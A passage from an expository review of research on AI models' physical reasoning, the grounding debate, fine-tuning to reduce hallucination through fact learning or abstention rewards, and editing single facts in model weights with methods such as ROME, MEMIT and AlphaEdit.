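Both methods worked very well on the tasks used in training. In the stability task, the copy trained by trial and error was right 94% of the time, and the copy trained on examples was right 97% of the time. Two copies trained to centre the top cube scored almost exactly 20 out of 20. When the researchers asked them to centre a cube lying beside the tower, which mainly requires a longer move, both scored slightly below zero.

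A tower's stability depends on how far its top cube is off centre, so a model that can centre the cube should also be able to judge stability. The copy trained on examples of centring judged stability correctly 62% of the time. For the copy trained by trial and error, the paper reports 79% in a table but 62% in the text. If 79% is correct, interaction helped in this case, but that wouldn't show a general benefit, because two other copies trained by trial and error judged stability less well than their counterparts trained on examples.

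Some of the low scores were due to answers in the wrong format. One copy had learned to reply with two numbers and often still did so when the new task required only one. Counting only valid replies raised its average score from 5.4 to 12.8. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, though, the copies trained to judge stability were right only about 60% of the time, below the human average.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations. These could easily decode a tower's stability, even in the original model, which often judged it wrongly. The model seems to represent stability without using that representation. However, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to tell whether the tower is stable. The probe may have detected little more than the positions of the coloured pixels, and a probe on the raw image might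 have done just as well.

They conclude that the models learned shortcuts specific to each task, but one of their own results suggests that some learning carried over between tasks. An older Qwen model that had practised centring cubes later learned to judge stability in fewer steps than a copy that hadn't.

The experiment is a limited test of learning through interaction, because the model made only one move and never saw what happened to the tower. A version with three images, which showed the result of an earlier move, didn't produce better transfer. The study also illustrates a problem with fixes made only in the weights, since a developer who checked only the training task would have seen a nearly perfect score and had little reason to suspect that it depended on the type of tower. A physics simulator used as a tool doesn't have this limitation.

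### What happens to a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, a study from October 2026, investigated where a video predictor loses track of an object. They examined V-JEPA 2, which has two parts. The encoder turns small pieces of a video into lists of numbers, and the predictor estimates the lists for pieces that are hidden. The test works as follows:

1. Generate two videos of a ball that are identical up to a certain moment. After that, the ball continues in one video and vanishes in the other.
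2. From that moment on, hide the strip of the image where the ball would be. The visible parts of the two videos are now the same.
3. Let the predictor fill in the hidden strip.
4. Compare the result with what the encoder produces when it receives each full video. The prediction counts as containing the ball if it is closer to the video in which the ball continues.

After a moving ball was hidden, the predictions of the medium-sized version of V-JEPA 2 still contained it in 92% of scenes at first, but in none 0.27 seconds later. When the ball was stationary, the predictions contained it in 41% of scenes on average from about half a second onwards, well below the 97–98% that copying the last visible image would have scored.

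The result partly depends on how much else is visible. During its original training, V-JEPA 2 saw only about a tenth of each video. When Xie and Alanwar hid about as much as in training, the medium-sized version's predictions contained the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the ball still disappeared almost at once from the smaller and larger versions' predictions. They suggest that when most of the frame is visible, the predictor fills the gap from neighbouring parts of the image instead of from earlier frames.

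The encoder's output contained the missing information. In another set of videos, a box closed over the ball and moved away. A linear probe on the encoder's output correctly classified whether the box contained the ball at least 91% of the time for the next 3.5 seconds. When Xie and Alanwar applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. This is better evidence of an unused representation than the tower study provides, because the researchers could compare the encoder's output with the predictor's. It isn't evidence of memory, though, because the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed.

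Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on artificial scenes with boxes. Before this training, its predictions contained the boxed ball in at most 17% of scenes. Afterwards, they contained it in every scene, and in 85–97% of scenes when the background came from real video. Its score on the original IntPhys test also rose from 84.2% to 93.3%.

Two comparisons suggest that the higher score on the intuitive physics test did not come from learning about boxes. Training on similar scenes without the box exercise raised the score to about 94%. Training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame, which contradicts the principle of continuity, still raised it to 88.7%.

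The box training had another side effect in the scenes with a hidden strip. When later frames showed that the ball had gone, the retrained predictor still filled it in for up to 1.6 seconds of the gap. It had learned to fill in balls, which helps when the ball is there but causes errors when it isn't.

Xie and Alanwar also give a reason to be careful with prediction error as a measure of surprise. On videos of an object vanishing from a closed hand, V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of movement and never matched the moments people found surprising. Some of the low scores on IntPhys 2 may therefore reflect a poor measure of surprise. Xie and Alanwar's own method avoids this problem, but they tested it mainly on simple generated scenes.

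### Physical information inside video models

If prediction error is an unreliable measure, researchers can train probes to look for physical information directly. Esmati, Nath and colleagues did this for three video generators in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026). These generators make a video by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. They normally have no activations for a video they didn't make, so the researchers ran the process backwards, from finished video to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to separate physically possible videos from impossible ones.

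Probes on the best generator averaged about 81% accuracy on the original IntPhys and a similar test called InfLevel. On IntPhys 2, accuracy per video was between roughly 55% and 68% for each of the four principles, across the three generators and versions of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found about 58% for a large version of V-JEPA 2.

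Esmati and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the compressed video that goes into the generator, a check that the tower study lacked. The probe did no better than chance, so the generator's own layers must have made the information easier to read. The researchers still caution that a successful probe doesn't show that a model represents physical laws.

The 55–68% range comes from simple probes, and more complex probes can find more. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used as the probe a small network that could compare different moments in a video. In one run, it classified individual IntPhys 2 videos correctly 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. They also used a stricter measure, which counts a set of four videos as correct only if both possible videos score higher than both impossible ones. Guessing would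 get one set in six right. The best average result was 73.9%, for VideoMAE.

A complex probe may learn the task instead of detecting what the model has learned. To check for this, Punzo and colleagues retrained the probe with shuffled labels, and its accuracy fell to about chance. When they shuffled the video frames, V-JEPA 2.1 still scored 61% on the stricter measure, but when they repeated a single frame, its score fell to about chance. The probe evidently needed several frames but not their order.

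That result suggests a shortcut for any judgment that depends on the direction or path of movement. It is less worrying for immutability, because a video of a cube turning into a cone contains both shapes whatever the order of the frames, and noticing both is a reasonable way to detect the change.

Together, these studies are good evidence that video models have some physical information, but they don't establish how much of it the models use. Esmati and colleagues disrupted each layer during generation and found that plausibility didn't fall most when they disrupted the layers where a probe could best read it. But they also used probes to measure the damage, so the experiment doesn't show that the videos became less realistic to a human viewer.

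### The grounding dispute

Song and colleagues mention a common explanation for failures of this kind: language models learn from text alone and lack grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they are about. The dispute over grounding goes back at least to 1990, when the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who use it. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in other Chinese words. The learner could look up definitions forever without finding out what any of the words referred to.

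Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to the senses and building the others from them. A system that could recognise horses and stripes by sight could then learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse. On this view, a system can learn a great deal from words, but only after it has learned what some of them mean through the senses.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, although it has never seen anything on land. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks.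 Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on the form of language (the words without anything they refer to) receives no data about that relation, so they conclude that it can't learn meaning. The conclusion doesn't cover systems trained on text together with images or other evidence about the world.

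The prediction about the bear now looks wrong, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about unfamiliar emergencies. Defenders of the argument can reply that the octopus heard only two people, while a model has learned from a vast number of texts, including many about bears. They can also reply that useful advice gets its meaning from the person who reads it. The second reply preserves the conclusion but makes it impossible to refute with any score on a written test.

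In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first released in 2023, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several meanings of "grounding", including a link to the senses and the ability to refer to things in the world. They argue that reference is what matters for meaning, and that it doesn't require senses or a body. In their view, it requires an internal state that carries information about something in the world, and a history that gives the state the function of carrying that information. An animal's alarm call can be about eagles because it tends to occur when eagles are present and has survived through evolution for that reason.

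Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can meet these conditions. Text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can then supply the right kind of training history, since people reward answers partly for being true. The argument is weaker if raters don't check the facts, because training then favours answers that look true, and it is less clear that the model's states have the function of tracking the world.

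Most of the experiments on common sense and physics don't settle this dispute. Winograd schemas and *BrainBench* measure whether answers are right, and Bender and Koller can accept that a model's answers are right without conceding that it understands them. The video models were trained on pictures, so studies of them can't show what a system can learn from text alone. Errors about physics also don't imply a failure of reference, since a person who misjudges whether a tower will fall is still talking about the tower.

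The block experiment is evidence against the idea that adding pictures and some interaction is enough to produce robust physical knowledge, although the interaction was minimal. The hidden-ball study shows how to test one of Mollo and Millière's conditions, because it measures whether an internal state carries information about an object that the system can't currently see. A comparable test for a text-only model would have to separate information about the world from information about what people usually write. It would also have to show that training had shaped the state to carry information about the world, which a probe alone can't do.

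We can count a language model's hallucinations without settling whether the model understands what it writes. Even if Bender and Koller are right, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" means nothing to the model that produces it, a reader can still understand the sentence and find that it is false.

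## Retraining a model to fabricate less

A developer can retrain a model to fabricate less by teaching it the facts it lacks or by teaching it to abstain when it lacks them. To teach facts, she collects questions with correct answers and fine-tunes the model until it gives those answers. To teach abstention, she first has to find out which questions the model can't answer. She can then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them, or use reinforcement learning that rewards an abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a right one.

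Teaching a model facts can damage what it already knew. Apart from that risk, it seems better than teaching the model to say it doesn't know, since users would rather have an answer.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and short questions based on Wikidata triples.

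To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the answer the model gave when it always took the most probable token, which they call the greedy answer, and 16 answers drawn at random. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
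| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, random draws sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" label was largely accurate. After training, the model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, whatever data the researchers used.

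They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when scores on separate questions peaked, the copies had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done little harm. After 50 passes they had learned everything, and their scores on other questions had fallen. A straight line described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

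test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half of the facts are unknown, a copy that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%. In the experiment, accuracy with this mixture fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% at the end. These copies never abstained, so the entire drop came from additional wrong answers.

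Training on unknown facts alone did much more damage. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end. Errors also became more likely on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where one place is located led to more errors on questions about who founded something else. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its existing knowledge. They tested only one model, which is now old, and the worst damage came from training for much longer than a careful developer would.

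### A habit of guessing or a collision between facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested them on other facts that the original model had reliably got right. The smallest model's accuracy on those facts reached 93% as it learned the format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. A copy trained only on known facts scored 96%.

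The habit of guessing is one possible cause, and spillover between similar facts that depend on the same weights is another. To compare the two, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning the codes lowered it by at most 4 points, however many it learned. In a comparison using 10,000 facts and two additional, intermediate kinds of name, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the model's activations for the names came closer to those for real cities.

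They explain this by treating each fact as a link between the activations for a subject and the output for its answer. For a small training step on a new fact, the effect on an old one is roughly:

change in an answer's score = step size × how much the step favours that answer × overlap between the two subjects

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan there, because the two names produce similar activations. The codes' activations overlap less with those of real city names, so the same push has less effect on where the model places real cities.

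This is good evidence that the damage depends on similarity. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model learned a habit of guessing, because a model might learn to guess about anything that looks like a city but not about codes. A test on questions that nobody can answer would help, since a model with a habit of guessing should answer more of them after training.

The experiments also produced a remedy called self-distillation. After one pass on known facts, the researchers froze a copy of the model. They then trained on the full set with an additional penalty:

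loss = error on the training answers + λ × divergence from the frozen copy's probabilities

The divergence measures how far the two models' token probabilities differ, and λ sets how much it counts. With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. Various methods that limit changes to the weights, including low-rank adapters, left accuracy on old facts at 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Keeping the weights close to their old values evidently isn't enough to preserve the model's old answers.

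Training only the attention steps also protected old facts, with 93% still correct, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This suits a developer who wants to change a model's style without changing its knowledge.

Both remedies also helped when Kaplan and colleagues trained on 15,000 general instructions, though ordinary fine-tuning did less damage in this case. Accuracy on old facts was 82.0% before training. It fell to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The paper emphasises a 7.4-point drop for ordinary fine-tuning, but measures it from the highest accuracy reached in any run, not from the accuracy before training.

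### Removing unknown facts from the training data

Developers often fine-tune a model to make it follow instructions, and the example answers happen to contain facts it doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried removing those facts with a method they call Recall Rewrite:

1. Another model splits each example answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
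2. The model that is going to be fine-tuned answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
4. The other model rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

They applied this to 3,468 examples for Qwen 3 4B, and 79% of the factual claims remained. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The number of unsupported claims in the table can be calculated from the two rows above it.

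| | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Factuality score | 34.1 | 76.4 |

The factuality score more than doubled, but every refusal counts as a perfect answer. The 248 biographies the second model wrote have an average score of about 52. Even that isn't directly comparable with the first model's score, because the second model refused to write about the people it had the least information on. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy, not to greater accuracy at the same share of questions answered.

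They also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the number of answers and refusals fixed. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Making half the claims known therefore brought almost no benefit, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship. The examples with only known claims also contained more claims each, which may have contributed to the difference.

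### Rewarding abstention

Gekhman and colleagues also tried a simpler approach: in the training set where half of the facts were unknown, they replaced each unknown answer with "I don't know". At the peak of training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions, abstained on the rest, and got 61.8% of its answers right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

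Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts to teach it when to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model produces a group of responses to each question, and training makes responses with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

Suppose a group contains two abstentions and two wrong answers. The average reward is −0.5, so training favours the abstentions. If the group instead contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and training discourages the abstention. An abstention scores above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the model learns to abstain on questions it would more often get wrong than right. A two-way reward gives −1 to anything except a right answer, so an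 abstention is never better than a guess, as in an ordinary test.

The table gives results for questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the models had no documents to consult. The researchers had trained the models on other CRAG questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama, two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
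| Llama, three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen, two-way reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

After retraining, Llama gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones. Qwen lost more of its right answers and ended up abstaining on two thirds of the questions.

Changing the reward for abstaining changes how many wrong and right answers a model gives. Wei and colleagues varied this reward for Llama, this time with retrieved documents. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it further to +0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points, but right answers by another 6.1 points.

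### What developers report

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. That could mean the model knows more, declines to answer more often, or both.

The company's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview separates right, wrong and uncertain answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's unofficial web version of part of the card, reports that Mythos Preview got 60.1% of an internal set of difficult questions right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The earlier Opus 4.6 got 41% right. More caution can't raise the number of right answers, so Mythos Preview must have recalled more facts. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one training method.

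Updates can also make hallucination worse. In late October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's addendum to the system card, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

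Both companies have since released newer flagships, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### One better score, several possible changes

Suppose a developer retrains a model and gives it the same 100 questions before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 30 | 35 |
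| Wrong share of answers given | 33% | 18% |

The net score is better and the model gives a third as many wrong answers, but at least three different changes could produce these totals:

- The model has become more cautious. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before, but it now needs more confidence to answer. It withholds 20 wrong answers and 15 right ones.
- The model discriminates better. Its confidence has become a more reliable guide to whether an answer is right, so it withholds more wrong answers than the old model would have if it had abstained equally often.
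- The model has forgotten things. It can no longer recall 15 of the facts, and it abstains because it really doesn't know them.

These can also occur together. The totals would be the same if the model had corrected 5 old errors and lost 20 right answers.

The developer can rule out one possibility from the totals alone. If the old model had withheld 35 of its 90 answers at random, it would have kept about 37 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The new model did better, so it doesn't abstain blindly. But the old model's confidence may have carried the same information all along. To find out what the training changed, the developer needs further tests:

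1. Compare the two models question by question. This shows which right answers became abstentions, which became errors, and whether the new model answers anything the old one couldn't.
2. Ask the withheld questions again and require an answer. If the new model gets the 15 missing facts right, it still knows them. If it fails even with different wordings and several attempts, it has probably forgotten them.
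3. Compare the models at equal coverage. The new model answered 55 questions, so take the old model's 55 most confident answers, using the probability of each answer or its agreement across repeated attempts. If 45 are right and 10 wrong, training added only caution, and a simple cut-off would have done the same job. If 40 are right and 15 wrong, discrimination has improved.
4. Repeat the comparison at other levels of coverage, on questions that neither model met in training. One level may flatter one of the models.

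The order matters because a model that has forgotten a fact is right to abstain, given what it now knows. The question-by-question comparison and the required answers show whether training the model to be more cautious also made it lose knowledge.

Models may have seen public test questions in training. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing scores on published and unpublished questions. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score was 0.2 points, so exposure to the published questions seems to have had little effect on these scores.

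### Caution and discrimination in the experiments

Becker and colleagues provide enough data for a rough separation. They gave their models equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions of three kinds, and their figures imply how often each model refused. Psychologists summarise such results with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of unanswerable questions refused) − z(share of answerable questions refused)

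The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model only becomes more cautious, both shares rise and d′ stays the same. If it discriminates better, d′ rises. This holds exactly only if the model's internal signal follows bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of question. The arrows run from ordinary fine-tuning to Recall Rewrite:

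| Unanswerable questions | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a false premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 1.37 → 1.12 |
| About invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 1.04 → 1.05 |
| With a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 0.72 → 0.88 |

The model got worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones on one kind of question, stayed the same on another and improved on the third. The average hardly changed, so most of the additional refusals reflect greater caution. The paper instead reports the F1 score, which rose on all three kinds. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refused with the share of its refusals that were justified.

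A difference in caution may also explain an apparent increase in hallucination. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, trained a small LLaMA model to give correct answers to some quiz questions and "I don't know" to others. One version chose the "I don't know" questions based on the small model's own mistakes, and the other based on a larger model's mistakes. After five passes, the version trained on the larger model's labels gave 1,134 wrong answers, compared with 426 for the other version. Wee and Baghdadi attribute the increase to training on knowledge the small model lacked. But right answers also rose, from 6,614 to 7,475. The larger model made fewer mistakes, so its labels contained fewer "I don't know" answers, and the small model may simply have learned to be less cautious.

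The results for the three-way reward are more encouraging. The share of CRAG questions that Llama answered fell by 29.6 percentage points, and right answers made up only 1.4 points of that drop. If Llama had withheld answers at random, they would have made up about 14. The abstentions were therefore highly selective, but the model already had some of the information it needed for this before the training. When Wei and colleagues sampled the untrained model repeatedly and took the majority response, it gave fewer wrong answers and abstained more, with no change to its weights.

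They also grouped responses by the model's confidence. Before training, a large share of even the most confident responses were wrong, and training reduced that share considerably. This suggests that the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but some of the improvement may come from confident replies of "I don't know", which the groups include.

Tests on the training subject can also miss changes elsewhere. Wei and colleagues compared their three-way reward with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. They made that reply the training answer for a factual question if none of 256 attempts at it was right. They then tested the retrained models on grade-school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 83.0% of them, and the model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%. The R-Tuning model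 abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. It gave wrong answers to 6.4%, down from the original model's 16.3%, so a developer who tracked only wrong answers would have recorded an improvement.

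## Editing a single fact in the weights

Retraining can have side effects far from its target, as when the R-Tuning model began abstaining on mathematics problems. Knowledge editing aims to avoid such effects by changing only the weights the model seems to use to recall one fact. If it worked perfectly, it would be much like correcting one row in a database.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

Many editing methods build on a study of GPT-2 by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They located facts with a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

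1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carries information the model needs for the answer.

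They repeated the third run for every token and layer, using 1,000 factual statements. In the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward blocks, not from attention.

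The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers act as a memory. The first half of a block turns the subject's name into a list of numbers called a key. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix, W, to produce another list called a value, which carries facts about the subject to later layers. Changing a fact would require changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

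### How ROME makes an edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits a single fact in a model's weights in three steps. For example, an editor might want the model to state, falsely, that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

1. Choose the key, k\*. The program runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie" and averages the keys at the last token of his name.
2. Solve for the value, v\*. With the weights fixed, the program replaces the block's output at that token with a trial list of numbers. It adjusts the list until the model gives "medicine" a high probability. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Pierre Curie is a", so that he remains a person.
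3. Insert the pair. The program changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

W k\* is the old value, so v\* − W k\* is the change the editor wants. The matrix C summarises which keys the model commonly uses, estimated from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row. Λ is a column, and multiplying it by a row gives a matrix the size of W with rank one, the same rank as the smallest LoRA adapter.

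The formula also shows what happens to everyone else. For any other key k, the output changes by s × (v\* − W k\*), where:

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

For Curie's own key, s is 1. If keys had only two numbers, C were ignored, and k\* were (2, 1), a subject with the key (1, −2) would have s = 0 and be unaffected. A subject with the key (2, 0) would have s = 4/5, so its output would shift by 80% of the change meant for Curie. C reduces such overlaps for common keys but can't remove them all.

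### The usual measures of success

Researchers usually score an edit on three measures. In the version Meng and colleagues used for CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 deliberately false edits, each measure compares two probabilities:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one, given the original prompt.
- Generalization applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt.
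- Specificity uses similar subjects for whom the old answer is true, such as other physicists. It is the share of prompts for which the model still finds the old answer more probable.

The table gives results for the largest GPT-2, in percent:

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

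Fine-tuning made the model produce the new answer, but for many neighbouring subjects as well, while ROME left the answers for those subjects largely unchanged. After the edit to the fact about Pierre Curie, the model generated text describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine, and it still gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main mathematical difference is that ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between all the new pairs and the old ones. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters,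 the model answered 96.7% of them correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts went from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it answered 21.0% of the edited facts and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) presented in *AlphaEdit*, adds a constraint to protect old facts. The program collects the keys for about 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix, K₀, and finds the directions that these keys don't use. A projection matrix, P, then removes every part of the planned change, Δ, that lies outside those directions. The result is:

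(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

The equation means that every key in the sample still produces its old value. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, efficacy was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, but specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The equation protects only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because few directions are completely unused and the program treats nearly unused ones as free.

### A new sibling for Prince

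A changed fact usually has consequences for other facts, which the three standard measures ignore. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to check them. One of its 5,000 or so edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The test has six criteria:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | What should happen |
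|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Prince joins the list |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession joins the list |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe joins the list, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe joins the list, because this is Prince's full name |
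| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson Prince's sibling? | No change: she still is |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Editing methods do badly on several of the RippleEdits tests. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used ROME to make 120 RippleEdits edits to Llama 2 7B. The edited model gave the new answer to the direct question 99% of the time and to questions that used another name for the subject 73% of the time. It passed only 20% of the tests on Compositionality I and 4% on Compositionality II. Other facts about the subject stayed intact in 53% of tests. In *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 single edits, AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliases and preservation but 21% on logical generalization and zero on Compositionality II.

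The way ROME and its successors store a fact probably explains much of this. They attach the new value to the key for "Prince", at the token where his name ends. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't include his name, so if the model works out who the founder is only after the edited layer, it doesn't use the new value. Meng and colleagues also found that edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to give Carminowe as Prince's sibling needs a second edit to give Prince as Carminowe's.

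Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. That advantage may depend on how the prompt is worded, because a different prompting method did worse than ROME on both compositionality tests in the study by Cao and colleagues.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, found that causal tracing poorly predicts which layers are good to edit, even though it is meant to find where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues had reported that edits worked best in roughly the region that tracing identified, so tracing may help locate the general area to edit but not the specific layer.

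Later work fits that reading. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary models with ones that fill in masked words in any order. In both, tracing pointed to early and middle feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject's name. The best layers to edit overlapped with these but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo tested layers to choose which to edit.

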